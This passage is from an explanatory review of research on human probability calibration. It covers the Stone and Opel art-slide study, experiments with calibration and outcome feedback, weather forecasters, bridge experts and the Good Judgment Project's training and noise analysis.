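Many earlier studies asked people to choose an answer and state the probability that it was right. Stone and Opel asked about an external event, the period of the artwork, because that method can hide discrimination. Their example is a doctor who estimates whether babies are male. She gives half of them a 75% chance and the other half 25%, and is perfectly calibrated. Her forecasts help separate boys from girls, and her resolution is 0.25², or 0.0625. If she has to name the likelier sex and state her confidence, she says 75% every time and her resolution is zero. Her Brier score is 0.1875 in both cases, because in the second her knowledge lowers the outcome variance instead of raising the resolution.

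More generally, suppose half the events happen and a judge with accuracy a performs equally well whether predicting that an event will happen or that it won't. Resolution for the external event is then the resolution for the judge's own correctness plus (a − ½)². "Discrimination" in this experiment therefore partly measures how many answers the judge gets right. Studies of language models usually measure only whether confidence separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones.

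Stone and Opel used both hard and easy slides to account for the hard-easy effect, which may make people who learn a subject look better calibrated merely because they now get more answers right. In an earlier handwriting experiment, training raised accuracy from 51% to 71% and calibration improved too, but the researchers attributed the better calibration to the task having become easier. Stone and Opel therefore had 50 other students classify 360 slides, and chose 100 hard ones (60% correct on average) and 100 easy ones (80% correct). Each round contained 50 of each. If the lecture changed only accuracy, overconfidence should fall on the hard slides and turn into underconfidence on the easy ones. If it also improved calibration itself, calibration should get better on the hard slides without getting worse on the easy ones.

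### What each treatment changed

To calculate overconfidence, Stone and Opel treated a 20% chance of the later period as 80% confidence in the earlier one. In the table, an asterisk marks a statistically significant change within a group.

| Slides and group | Overconfidence | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, calibration feedback | 0.188 → 0.106* | 0.095 → 0.067* | 0.048 → 0.039 | 0.293 → 0.259* | 56% → 58% |
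| Hard, lecture | 0.176 → 0.184 | 0.094 → 0.090 | 0.054 → 0.092* | 0.287 → 0.233* | 57% → 71%* |
| Hard, control | 0.188 → 0.168 | 0.094 → 0.093 | 0.055 → 0.056 | 0.286 → 0.273 | 58% → 60% |
| Easy, calibration feedback | 0.042 → −0.022* | 0.053 → 0.048 | 0.106 → 0.116 | 0.187 → 0.176 | 73% → 75% |
| Easy, lecture | 0.041 → 0.112* | 0.046 → 0.049 | 0.109 → 0.141* | 0.177 → 0.152* | 74% → 81%* |
| Easy, control | 0.049 → 0.023 | 0.047 → 0.045 | 0.112 → 0.135* | 0.175 → 0.153 | 75% → 79%* |

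(The paper's figures for the calibration-feedback group on hard slides after training are slightly inconsistent. The changes it lists elsewhere imply a calibration error of 0.070 and a Brier score of 0.254.)

Calibration feedback lowered average confidence (accuracy plus overconfidence) from 75% to 69% on the hard slides and from 77% to 72% on the easy ones, while accuracy rose by only two points on each. These students mostly stopped using 0% and 100%, the most common answers in the other two groups, and gave probabilities between 30% and 70% instead. The probabilities they gave matched the outcomes only slightly better than the other groups' did.

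The students' feedback graphs combined hard and easy slides, so the students could not see from them that the two kinds needed different corrections. They had been overconfident by 19 points on the hard slides and 4 points on the easy ones. Their confidence fell by a fairly similar amount on both, leaving them overconfident by 11 points on the hard slides and underconfident by 2 on the easy ones. A refit with a single scale for all cases has the same weakness.

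The lecture raised confidence on the hard slides by about 15 points, and accuracy rose by 14, so the earlier overconfidence remained. On the easy slides, it raised confidence by about 14 points, but accuracy rose by only 7.

Even so, the lecture group had the larger improvement in Brier score on the hard slides. Its score fell by 0.054, of which 0.038 came from better resolution and 0.005 from lower calibration error. The other 0.011 came from a difference between the two sets of hard slides. They had different shares of works from the later period, so outcome variance fell from 0.246 to 0.236 for everyone. This also accounts for most of the control group's improvement.

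The lecture's gain in resolution was also roughly what the increase in correct answers would produce on its own. By the formula above, a rise in accuracy from 57% to 71% adds about 0.04 to resolution. The calculation is rough because the slides were not split evenly between earlier and later periods, but it gives no evidence that the students became better at telling which of their own answers were right.

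### Why the lecture did not reduce overconfidence

Teaching people about a subject can remove their overconfidence. Fischhoff and Slovic (1978), in *A Little Learning*, gave people five minutes to study ten handwriting samples, half by Americans and half by Europeans. People who studied labeled samples then classified 77% of new samples correctly, with an average confidence of 74.5%. People who studied the same samples without labels classified 53% correctly, with an average confidence of 64.5%. The labels raised accuracy by 24 points but confidence by only 10, so overconfidence disappeared.

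Stone and Opel suggest that their lecture presented each period's characteristics as firm rules, and that students assumed anyone who had learned the rules could classify nearly everything. People who study examples have to work out their own rules and may expect less of them. This explanation is plausible but untested, since the experiments also differed in their materials and in how much people learned. Stone and Opel consider the students' mistake reasonable because the students knew they had learned something but had no way to judge how much.

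### Comparisons with the control group

Stone and Opel concluded that calibration and discrimination are separate skills that need separate training. A change within one group is not enough to show this, because practice or a different set of slides could also have caused it. The control group, for example, improved its resolution on the easy slides without any training. The better test is whether a trained group changed more than the control group did.

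By that test, the lecture's effect on discrimination is clear for the hard slides (p < 0.001) but not for the easy ones, where resolution rose by 0.032 after the lecture and 0.023 without it (p = 0.46). The lecture also increased overconfidence on the easy slides relative to the control group (p < 0.001), but had no significant effect on overconfidence on the hard slides.

The evidence for calibration feedback is weaker. Calibration feedback reduced overconfidence more than no training did on the hard slides, but the difference was only just significant (p = 0.05), and on the easy slides it was not significant (p = 0.21). Calibration error did not differ significantly between any groups on either set of slides. The feedback group came closest to having significantly lower calibration error than the control group on the hard slides (p = 0.07).

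Calibration error may have been too noisy to show an effect. Each student made only 50 judgments, using as many as eleven probabilities, so a typical group of slides given the same probability contained four or five. The share of slides in each group that came from the later period therefore depended heavily on chance, which inflates calibration error. Overconfidence is less affected because it compares two averages over all 50 slides. Stone and Opel relied mainly on overconfidence, partly because random error would dilute the calibration measure.

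Luck also inflates resolution. Someone who guessed at random but used all eleven probabilities would have an expected resolution of about 0.05 on the hard slides, roughly what the students scored before training. Using fewer probabilities lowers the expected score. The feedback group's small drop from 0.048 to 0.039 may therefore reflect its narrower range of answers, and could hide a slight improvement in discrimination.

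The claim that neither treatment affected the skill it wasn't meant to train is based on differences that were not statistically significant, in groups of 25 to 30 people. On the hard slides, the change in resolution was 0.0105 lower after calibration feedback than in the control group. If this comparison was about as precise as the one for the lecture, the data are compatible with effects from a loss of 0.03 to a gain of 0.01, relative to the control group. That range excludes a benefit as large as the lecture's, which was 0.037 on the same measure, but it doesn't exclude a small benefit.

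The experiment therefore gives good evidence that learning about art did not teach students how confident to be, but only modest evidence that calibration feedback did. Later studies support the narrower finding that such feedback lowers confidence. In *Thinking without knowing* by Stone, Parker and colleagues (2023), personal calibration graphs cut average confidence about blackjack strategy from 78% to 72% without a significant effect on accuracy. In *Automated calibration training for forecasters* by Stone, Luu and colleagues (2023), trained participants were also less confident than an untrained control group when forecasting baseball games and a modified blackjack game.

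Lower confidence is an improvement only for people who are overconfident. In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel tested 70 Canadian analysts before and after a commercial course. The analysts had been overconfident when giving ranges for city populations, and the course reduced this. But they had been underconfident on true-or-false questions about the same subject, and they became more so. The study had no control group, but its results suggest that the analysts learned to be less confident in general rather than to judge when confidence was justified. This could also explain the improvement in Stone and Opel's experiment, because the students were overconfident on both kinds of slides at the start. Their feedback also included explicit advice about extreme answers, so they could have improved by following the advice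 without learning anything from the graph.

Stone and Opel recommend that training programmes combine both treatments. No group received both, so it is unknown whether calibration feedback would have removed the overconfidence that remained after the lecture.

### Implications for outcome feedback

Stone and Opel point out that neither treatment was outcome feedback. The graph summarised how 100 judgments had turned out without revealing which were right, and the lecture taught the features of each period. The lecture group's quiz on 20 earlier slides came closest to outcome feedback, since it may have revealed some answers.

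Real outcome feedback in this task would have given students the correct period after each slide. In principle, they could have used it to improve either calibration or discrimination. They could have constructed the calibration graph themselves by tallying their stated probabilities and the results, and discovered some of what the lecturer told them by comparing works from different periods. Both are harder than being given the graph or the lecturer's explanation. A tally, for instance, needs many judgments to be informative, because someone who is perfectly calibrated will still get six or fewer right out of ten answers given at 80% about one time in eight.

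The experiment does not show whether people would do this work. Half an hour of teaching changed the limit on the students' discrimination, so that limit came partly from what they knew and not only from what the slides contained. The experiment also gives a reason to expect that feedback will improve discrimination little if people use it only to adjust their general level of confidence.

People sometimes learn about a subject from outcomes alone. In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* (Staal, Katarya and colleagues, 2023), some interns diagnosed 20 chest X-rays and were told only whether each diagnosis was right. On ten new X-rays, these interns were correct 65% of the time, compared with 49% for interns who had received no feedback. Their confidence also tracked their accuracy more closely, but the researchers could not tell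 whether this was because they judged their confidence better or because they diagnosed better.

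## Experiments that gave people outcomes or scores on their confidence

The medical interns improved after finding out only whether each diagnosis was right, but it was unclear what they had learned. Psychologists have investigated this by varying whether they give people the outcome of each judgment, a report on their calibration, a score, or some combination of these. Calibration reports have usually reduced overconfidence without improving discrimination. Outcome feedback has had less consistent effects on calibration, but it has sometimes improved discrimination.

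### Calibration reports on general knowledge

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, gave people 11 sessions of 200 two-option general-knowledge questions each. After each session, participants received a calibration graph, a Brier score and measures of calibration and overconfidence, and spent five to ten minutes discussing them. Calibration improved considerably, but almost all the improvement came right after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions had the same result.

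The researchers never told participants which answers were correct, so the reports, like the graphs in the art-history experiment, contained no information about the subject. Stone and Opel note that the training did not improve discrimination. The speed of learning also suggests that people made a simple adjustment to their numbers. The training carried over modestly to several related tasks but not to two others.

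Three months to a year later, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff retested 15 of the trained people and compared them with 12 untrained people and eight experts (*How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, 1980). The experts were psychologists and research assistants familiar with the research on overconfidence. Everyone answered 500 questions, such as whether Las Vegas or Miami has more people. A question counted as hard if the two numbers being compared, such as the cities' populations, were close.

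| Group | Correct | Overconfidence | Calibration error | Sensitivity to difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68% | 0.057 | 0.0118 | 0.37 |
| Trained | 67% | −0.029 | 0.0055 | 0.30 |
| Experts | 75% | −0.068 | 0.0100 | 0.60 |

Sensitivity to difficulty is the rise in average confidence from hard to easy questions divided by the rise in accuracy, so a value of 1 would mean that confidence rose as much as accuracy. The trained people were better calibrated than the untrained, but no more sensitive to difficulty. They seem to have learned to lower their confidence on all questions, easy or hard. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff warn that the trained group's better calibration may have been partly luck, because the test was about as hard as the training questions. The experts were the most sensitive to difficulty, but all eight were underconfident, apparently because they were determined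 to avoid overconfidence, the error they studied.

### Four kinds of feedback on football forecasts

*The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (Benson and Önkal, 1992) compared outcome feedback with calibration feedback. In each of four weekly sessions, participants predicted the winners of 55 college football games and gave each prediction a probability from 50% to 100%. Before each of the last three sessions, they received one of four kinds of feedback. The outcome group saw its forecasts from the previous week next to the actual scores. The other groups received feedback on their calibration, their resolution, or the components of Yates's covariance decomposition of the Brier score. Those components include the difference between average forecasts for events that happened and events that did not, and the amount of scatter in the forecasts.

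Calibration feedback improved calibration and reduced overconfidence, but did not change resolution. The improvement came in one step, between the second and third sessions. Outcome feedback had very little effect on overall performance. Niu and Harvey (2022), in *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts*, add that in the group given outcome feedback, overconfidence fell, but calibration, scatter and the Brier score got worse, and resolution did not change. Average overconfidence can fall while calibration worsens, because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel in the average.

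Resolution feedback and covariance feedback worked little better than outcome feedback. Stone and Opel reported that people who received resolution feedback did not improve on any measure. This is unsurprising, because learning that your 80% forecasts come true no more often than your 60% forecasts does not help you tell which outcomes are more likely.

Feedback on performance also led all three groups that received it to switch from two-digit probabilities, such as 0.73, to one-digit ones, such as 0.7. The calibration and resolution groups also used fewer different probabilities. Luck inflates calibration error, as it did with the art slides, and inflates it more when people use more probabilities. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster who uses J different probabilities in N forecasts, the expected calibration error is about J × p(1 − p)/N, where p(1 − p) is a typical outcome variance. With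 55 forecasts and p = 0.7, that is 0.038 for ten probabilities and 0.019 for five. Using fewer probabilities could therefore have improved the score without any learning. This probably doesn't explain the whole result, because the resolution group also used fewer probabilities and did not improve.

Benson and Önkal's experiment had no group without feedback, as Niu and Harvey point out, so the changes in the outcome-feedback group may have come from practice. The advantage of calibration feedback over outcome feedback is better supported, because both groups had the same practice.

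### How outcome feedback improved discrimination

An experiment by Baranski and Petrusic contradicts the rule these results suggest, that feedback can correct the scale but cannot improve discrimination. Twenty students judged which of two short lines on a screen was nearer to, or farther from, a central marker, and then typed their confidence. Each made 384 judgments in one session. Half of the students saw "Correct" or "Incorrect" after each confidence rating, and the other half got no feedback.

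| Group | Correct | Average confidence | Calibration error | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 74.7% | 78.2% | 0.031 | 0.002 |
| Feedback | 74.0% | 83.7% | 0.023 | 0.013 |

Resolution was significantly better with feedback (p < 0.009), but the difference in calibration error was not significant (p > 0.12). With only ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement in calibration. Both groups remained overconfident on the hardest comparisons, by 17 points without feedback and 23 points with it.

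Accuracy was almost the same in the two groups, so feedback did not help the students see the lines better. Instead, feedback seems to have helped them recognise when they had seen the lines well. Students without feedback often gave low confidence ratings on easy comparisons that they got right.

Suppose someone has a clear impression in half of her judgments and a hazy one in the rest. She is right 90% of the time when the impression is clear and 60% when it is hazy, but she states 75% confidence in every case. She is perfectly calibrated, so a calibration graph would show nothing to correct. If she learns whether each answer was right, she can notice that most of her errors follow hazy impressions. She can then state 90% and 60%, which raises her resolution from zero to 0.15², or 0.0225, and lowers her Brier score from 0.1875 to 0.165. Outcome feedback makes this possible because it refers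 to a particular case, whose features she may still remember, while a calibration report combines many cases and discards those features.

In this example, feedback helps the person use information that she already had but left out of her stated confidence, but it does not remove the limit set by her eyesight. Baranski and Petrusic suggest that people learn mostly from being told they are wrong, since those who hear "Correct" almost every time have little reason to change their ratings. But their experiment doesn't show whether the students learned anything lasting, because the students never continued the task without feedback. The messages may only have made them pay more attention.

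In an earlier experiment, Sharp, Cutler and Penrod gave participants feedback reports after each session of general-knowledge questions, and also found that feedback improved resolution but not calibration. Stone and Opel doubt that result because participants left more than a third of the questions unanswered, and because feedback may have led them to use a larger number of distinct probabilities, which inflates measured resolution.

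### Questions that share the same cues

Outcomes can teach people which cues matter only if the same cues recur. Niu and Harvey reviewed earlier experiments and found that outcome feedback tended to reduce bias in confidence when the questions were related, but not when they covered unrelated facts. In an experiment by Winman and Juslin, people judged which of two causes of death was more common in Sweden. Overconfidence disappeared among those given feedback and did not return when the feedback stopped, but it persisted among those given none. Subbotin had people compare the sizes of European capitals or countries. Feedback reduced underconfidence on easy comparisons but had no effect on overconfidence on hard ones. When the questions were unrelated, feedback had no effect.

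Outcome feedback can also help when questions are related. Suppose a person is 70% sure of a rule that settles all twenty questions in a quiz. If she honestly states 70% for each answer, she will be miscalibrated, because either all twenty answers will be right or all will be wrong. If she learns the outcome of each question before answering the next, she will know after the first one whether the rule works. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, prove a more general result. People whose probabilities are consistent with one another should always expect to be calibrated if they know all previous outcomes. Without that knowledge, they should expect to be calibrated on a set of similar events only if they regard the events as independent. The result concerns what people should expect of themselves and doesn't guarantee that feedback will make them calibrated.

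The format of the outcomes may matter too. In *Effects of feedback on probabilistic forecasts of stock prices*, Önkal and Muradoğlu (1995) found that both simple outcome feedback and detailed calibration reports improved calibration. But forecasting skill improved only when they presented the outcomes in the same format as the forecasts, which presumably made the two easier to compare.

### Less bias but more noise in inflation forecasts

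Learners can also respond to the part of an outcome that is due to chance. Niu and Harvey showed people ten years of inflation figures for a country and asked them to forecast the next year's rate, which is a quantity rather than a probability. The 87 people in the analysis each made forecasts for ten unnamed countries and then for ten more. One group learned the actual rate after each of the first ten forecasts, while the other received no feedback.

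People overestimated inflation by an average of 0.38 percentage points without feedback and 0.22 with it. The difference persisted after feedback stopped, so a temporary burst of effort does not fully explain it. But the feedback group's forecasts were also more erratic. The part of each error that a participant's general trend did not explain averaged 0.78 points with feedback and 0.68 without. The two effects cancelled out, and the average absolute error was 0.88 points in both groups. Niu and Harvey suggest that seeing the outcomes made inflation look more volatile, and that people imitated this volatility in their later forecasts.

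Participants also stated the probability that each forecast was within 20% of the actual rate. In the second set of countries, average confidence was 47% in the feedback group and 60% in the other group, but only a little over a fifth of the forecasts in each group were that close. The groups' Brier scores were 0.28 and 0.36, respectively, whereas someone who always stated 23% would have scored about 0.18. The feedback group was still far too confident, by 24 points in both sets. It was less overconfident than the other group mainly because overconfidence among people without feedback rose from 29 points in the first set to 38 in the second. Feedback also did not change how strongly overconfidence depended on the difficulty of the forecast. In a second experiment, more frequent feedback had no greater effect.

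### A score after every answer

Martin and Mandel (2025), in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, tested training that would be cheap to give to large numbers of people. In two experiments, 610 and 871 participants chose which of two urban areas had the larger population and stated their confidence. One group learned whether each answer was right and, after each block of questions, their percentage correct. Another group also received a score for each answer and, after each block, a measure of their overall over- or underconfidence. Neither form of feedback improved calibration.

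The score was the Practical scoring rule, a version of the logarithmic score designed to be easier to understand. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (Greenberg, 2018) describes scoring rules for this purpose and bases their desired properties on user testing. But a score for one answer is a poor guide to what a person should change. Under any proper scoring rule that rewards confidence in the right answer, even a perfectly calibrated person would have scored better with higher confidence whenever they were right and lower confidence whenever they were wrong. Only the average over many answers shows whether a person is overconfident or underconfident.

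Participants in the second feedback group did receive such a summary, so their lack of improvement needs another explanation, possibly too little training. But many sessions may not be necessary. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants answered 200 questions before each report, and nearly all their improvement followed the first report. *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, 2023) reports a modest reduction in overconfidence after less than 30 minutes of training, in a study of 153 business students who forecast football games over 11 weeks. That study was exploratory and relied on statistical matching to compare participants, so it is weaker evidence than Martin and Mandel's larger experiments.

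Martin and Mandel point out that successful training has usually involved intensive sessions with experienced facilitators. A facilitator can explain a graph and suggest what to change. But the commercial course that Kelly and Mandel tested on Canadian intelligence analysts was online and self-paced. It took three to four hours and combined six practice tests, which gave outcome and calibration feedback, with explicit techniques for adjusting confidence. In one technique, someone who is 80% confident chooses between winning $1,000 if she is right and spinning a wheel that gives her an 80% chance of winning $1,000. If she prefers the wheel, her confidence is too high. In another, people assume that their answer is wrong and try to explain why. Any effect of the course could have come from these techniques rather than the feedback.

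The choice of task and measure seems more important. Kelly and Mandel tested analysts on city populations, as Martin and Mandel had tested their participants. The course improved calibration only when the analysts gave ranges, and it had taught them to start with extremely wide ones. On true-or-false comparisons of two cities, which were closer to Martin and Mandel's task, the analysts became more underconfident. Their accuracy also fell from 80% to 76%, so their confidence must have fallen by more than four points for their underconfidence to increase.

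The two studies therefore conflict less than they appear to, since neither found better calibration when people compared two cities. Among the analysts, improvement on one kind of question was unrelated to improvement on the other (r = −0.06), which is hard to explain if they had become better in general at judging their own knowledge. Coaching may still matter, but none of these studies varied it while keeping the task and the feedback the same.

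### How many outcomes it takes to see a gap

Suppose a person wants to know whether the answers she gives with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time or only 70%, and she starts out considering the two equally likely. One right answer raises the probability of the 90% rate from 50% to 56%, while one wrong answer would instead lower it to 25%. Errors are therefore more informative but less common, and neither result comes close to settling the question.

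If the true rate is p, the share of right answers in n independent judgments has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n).

If a person's true rate of correct judgments is 70%, the share correct in a sample of 100 has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, so it will usually fall between 61% and 79%. The table shows roughly how many judgments a person needs at one level of stated confidence to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between confidence and accuracy with a standard significance test.

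| Stated confidence | True rate | Judgments needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 25 |
| 80% | 70% | 140 |
| 75% | 70% | 610 |

A calibration report tallies the learner's results for her, but luck can still affect them. *The Psychology of Confidence*, Perceptronics' final report on a later research project by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, warns that small samples can give unreliable feedback to people trying to improve.

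In a session of 200 questions, the standard error for overall accuracy is about 3 points. If a person spreads those answers evenly over six levels of confidence, the standard error at each level is about 8 points. The first report in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's training could therefore reveal a ten-point overall bias, but only roughly where on the scale it lay. With the 55 games in one of Benson and Önkal's sessions, the standard error for overall accuracy is about 6 points. Two sessions reduce it to about 4, which may be why their participants improved only after the second round of feedback.

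The course that Kelly and Mandel tested used even smaller samples. People answered 20 true-or-false questions and were told they were not yet calibrated if the number they got right differed by more than two from the number they expected. A perfectly calibrated person who was 70% confident in every answer would fail that test about 22% of the time.

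## Weather forecasters, bridge players and geopolitical forecasting tournaments

Even 200 questions are enough to detect only a fairly large gap between confidence and accuracy, but some people see thousands of outcomes over a career. American weather forecasters have given the public daily probabilities of rain since the 1960s. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Can Weather Forecasters Formulate Reliable Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature?*, found such forecasts very well calibrated, and psychologists still use them as the standard example of good calibration.

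*Facing Uncertainty in the Game of Bridge* (Keren, 1987) found similar skill in expert bridge players, who were almost perfectly calibrated, while amateurs were overconfident. Before playing each hand, players stated the probability that the contract would succeed. A contract is a partnership's commitment to win a certain number of the hand's 13 tricks.

Both groups of experts repeatedly judge the same kind of case and learn an indisputable outcome within minutes or a day. Political experts, by contrast, were persistently overconfident in a long-running survey that the psychologist Philip Tetlock published in 2005, and no more accurate than people forecasting outside their own field. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, note that these experts lacked not only timely, unambiguous feedback but also practice, training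 in using probabilities and rewards for accuracy.

Comparing experts with amateurs cannot show which of these differences matters. Bridge players who misjudge their chances tend to lose, so many of them presumably never become experts. Experts also know more, and knowledge alone can remove overconfidence. Suppose an amateur and an expert both use the scale of the reporter described earlier, which is right for evidence of strength d = 2. If the amateur's evidence has strength 1, she will be overconfident, as the reporter was on hard claims. If the expert's has strength 2, he will be 84% confident and right 84% of the time. He is perfectly calibrated even though he converts evidence into probabilities exactly as she does.

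### The Good Judgment Project

The Good Judgment Project tested training by assigning it at random. It was one of five university-based teams in a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for events such as Serbia becoming an official candidate for European Union membership by the end of 2011. They could revise a forecast at any time, and their Brier score on a question was averaged over all the days it was open.

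Everyone in the tournament received outcome feedback. Once ten questions had closed, forecasters could see their average Brier score and their rank on a leaderboard, which the organisers updated whenever another question closed. The experiment therefore tested what training and teamwork add for people who already receive outcome feedback, not whether the feedback itself helps.

*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes the training, which took less than an hour. In the first year, one group took a module on probability, which taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, use statistical models where they could and watch for common biases. It also explained the difference between calibration and resolution. According to Moore and colleagues, the training included a quiz in which people stated their confidence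 in each answer and then learned how accurate they had been. A second group learned to question their assumptions and imagine best and worst cases. The organisers combined the two modules in the second year, and later added advice on updating forecasts and on political institutions.

The table shows the average Brier scores, halved to match the scale used in earlier sections.

| Year | No training | Training | Improvement |
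|---|---|---|---|
| 1, probability module | 0.21 | 0.19 | 10% |
| 1, scenario module | 0.21 | 0.19 | 11% |
| 2 | 0.195 | 0.17 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.175 | 7% |

The difference was statistically significant every year, which is impressive for an hour of training. But the scenario module did as well as the probability module, so the benefit may not have come from anything specific to calibration. The analysis also includes only people who forecast more than 30 questions in a year. If training affected who kept forecasting, the groups compared were no longer strictly randomized.

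### How training and teams changed confidence

Moore and colleagues analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people over the first three years. The organisers assigned some people to work alone and others to online teams of about 15, whose members shared information and criticised each other's reasoning. Confidence here is the probability that a forecaster gave to the outcome they considered most likely.

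| Group | Confidence | Correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| Team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

Among people working alone, training halved overconfidence, mainly by lowering confidence. Teams were more accurate and slightly more confident. Training had about as large an effect within teams, but that effect was not statistically significant.

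Lower average confidence explains little of the improvement in Brier scores. If forecasts are 4.3 percentage points too confident across the whole scale, removing that gap lowers the Brier score by 0.043², or about 0.002, but training improved scores by 0.01 to 0.025. Chang and colleagues note that a 2014 analysis by Mellers, Ungar and colleagues found that training had improved resolution as well as calibration.

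Forecasters erred most obviously when they claimed to be certain. They did so in 7.8% of forecasts, and only 84% of those came true, compared with 90% of forecasts made with 95% confidence. These claims of certainty were least accurate when people made them soon after a question opened. Moore and colleagues compare this to a baseball player swinging for a home run.

The leaderboard may have encouraged such gambles. The Brier score is proper, but coming first is a different goal from getting the best expected score. Suppose a forecaster states 0.5% for an event that has a 5% chance. In 95% of cases the event doesn't happen and her score improves by 0.0025. In the other 5% it worsens by 0.0875, so she loses on average. But over a short run of questions she will probably come out ahead of her honest rivals. Some of the tournament's best forecasters seem to have behaved this way. In the last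 ten days before a question closed, they underestimated the chance of a surprise.

### Three years of experience

Confidence and accuracy rose together during the competition. In the first month of the first year, average confidence was 59.0% and accuracy was 57.0%. In the last month of the third year, they were 76.4% and 76.1%. But the questions changed over that time, so these figures don't show that people learned. Moore and colleagues therefore followed individual questions as well. As a question's closing date approached, forecasters became more accurate and more confident at about the same rate, and remained slightly overconfident.

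This is good evidence that the forecasters adjusted their confidence to the available information, but not that feedback taught them to do so. Calibration improved somewhat within each tournament year, but people with three years of experience were no better calibrated than people with one. Chang and colleagues also found that taking part in an earlier year did not significantly improve Brier scores. In the third year, untrained veterans scored 9% worse than untrained newcomers. That comparison is unfair to the veterans, because some of the newcomers had come from rival teams in the same tournament, and the organisers had moved the best 2% of veterans into a separate group.

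The forecasters may have had too little feedback to detect such small errors. The average person forecast 65 questions, and questions stayed open for 114 days on average. With 65 outcomes, the standard error for a person's accuracy is about 6 percentage points, but average overconfidence was 2 points. A weather forecaster who issues a probability of rain every day gets 65 outcomes in about two months.

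Moore and colleagues compare the tournament forecasters to Murphy and Winkler's meteorologists, whose next-day rain forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.13. The tournament forecasters averaged 0.14 in the last week of a question and 0.10 on the last day. This comparison is weak evidence of calibration, because Brier scores also depend on how predictable the events are, and many political questions are nearly settled a day before they close. The small gap between the tournament forecasters' confidence and their accuracy is better evidence of their calibration.

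### Bias, information and noise

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, tried to explain how training and the tournament's other methods improved forecasts. Their model separates three causes of error. Bias is a consistent tendency to state probabilities that are too high or too low. Information is how much of the relevant evidence a forecaster uses. Noise is variation in the forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome.

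One of their examples shows why noise matters. Two forecasters predict whether two fair coins will both land heads, which happens 25% of the time. The first learns how one coin landed, so she should state 50% after heads and 0% after tails. She is then perfectly calibrated, with a resolution of 0.0625 and a Brier score of 0.125. The second sees the same coin and an unrelated coin that he mistakes for the other one, so he states 100% if both show heads and 0% otherwise. He has the same useful information as she does, but the unrelated coin adds noise to his forecasts.

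The forecaster's 100% forecasts come true half the time, and his 0% forecasts come true one time in six. Noise has raised his calibration error from zero to 0.083 and cut his resolution to 0.021, so his Brier score is 0.25. Recalibration would change his forecasts to 50% and 17% and lower his score to 0.167. It could not lower the score to 0.125, because recalibrating does not reveal which of his forecasts the wrong coin affected.

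The full model imagines adding up all the evidence for and against an event, including evidence that has yet to appear, as a number Z*. The event happens if Z* is above zero. The forecaster's reading of the evidence is another number, Z. Both have normal distributions, and

bias = mean of Z − mean of Z*

information = Cov(Z, Z*)

noise = Var(Z) − Cov(Z, Z*).

Z* has a variance of 1, so information runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect foresight). The forecaster's stated probability is Φ(Z/√(1 − information)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This formula assumes that forecasters don't know about their own bias and noise. If they knew, they would correct for them, and a noisy forecaster would look exactly like a noiseless one with less information.

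Nobody can observe Z or Z*, so the model estimates bias, information and noise from how forecasts vary and how they relate to outcomes over many questions. Satopää and colleagues used between 87 and 191 yes-or-no questions for each comparison, and took the forecasts that stood 30 days before each question was resolved. They reworded the answers so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo. They first treated all values of the three quantities as equally likely, then used the data to update these probabilities for two groups at once, such as trained and untrained forecasters.

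The researchers divided up the difference in Brier score by switching the untrained group's bias, information and noise to the trained group's values one at a time and calculating how the expected score changed. Because the result depends on the order of the switches, they averaged over all six possible orders. The table gives each component's share of the improvement, calculated from their results. "Superforecasters" are the top 2% of each year's forecasters, whom the organisers put into elite teams the following year.

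| Comparison | Fall in Brier score | Bias | Information | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, individuals | 7% | 11% | 0% | 89% |
| Training, teams | 12% | 7% | 11% | 82% |
| Teams, untrained people | 14% | 26% | 14% | 59% |
| Teams, trained people | 18% | 34% | 21% | 45% |
| Superforecasters instead of trained teams | 33% | 30% | 19% | 51% |

Noise reduction was the largest component in every comparison, and for training it was almost the only one. Satopää and colleagues found this surprising, because the organisers had designed the training to reduce bias. The organisers taught people to start from base rates, but trained individuals overestimated the chance of change almost as much as untrained ones did. About 19% of the events happened, by the model's estimate. Someone who forecast 19% every time would have scored about 0.15, better than the trained individuals' average of 0.19,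 although nobody knew the 19% rate in advance.

### Noise as a fault of both kinds

Bias in this model is a mapping error, and low information limits discrimination. Noise is harder to classify because it harms both calibration and discrimination. It pushes forecasts too far from the base rate, which makes them overconfident. Satopää and colleagues count overconfidence as noise and use "bias" only for consistently overestimating or underestimating the chance of change. Their finding that training reduced noise is therefore compatible with the finding that it reduced overconfidence.

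The model also shows how much discrimination noise destroys. A forecaster with information γ and noise δ, after ideal recalibration, does as well as a noise-free forecaster with information

γ²/(γ + δ).

Trained and untrained individuals both had information of 0.34, but training lowered noise from 0.91 to 0.70. The formula gives discrimination of 0.09 for untrained individuals and 0.11 for trained ones, so training improved discrimination a little without giving people new information.

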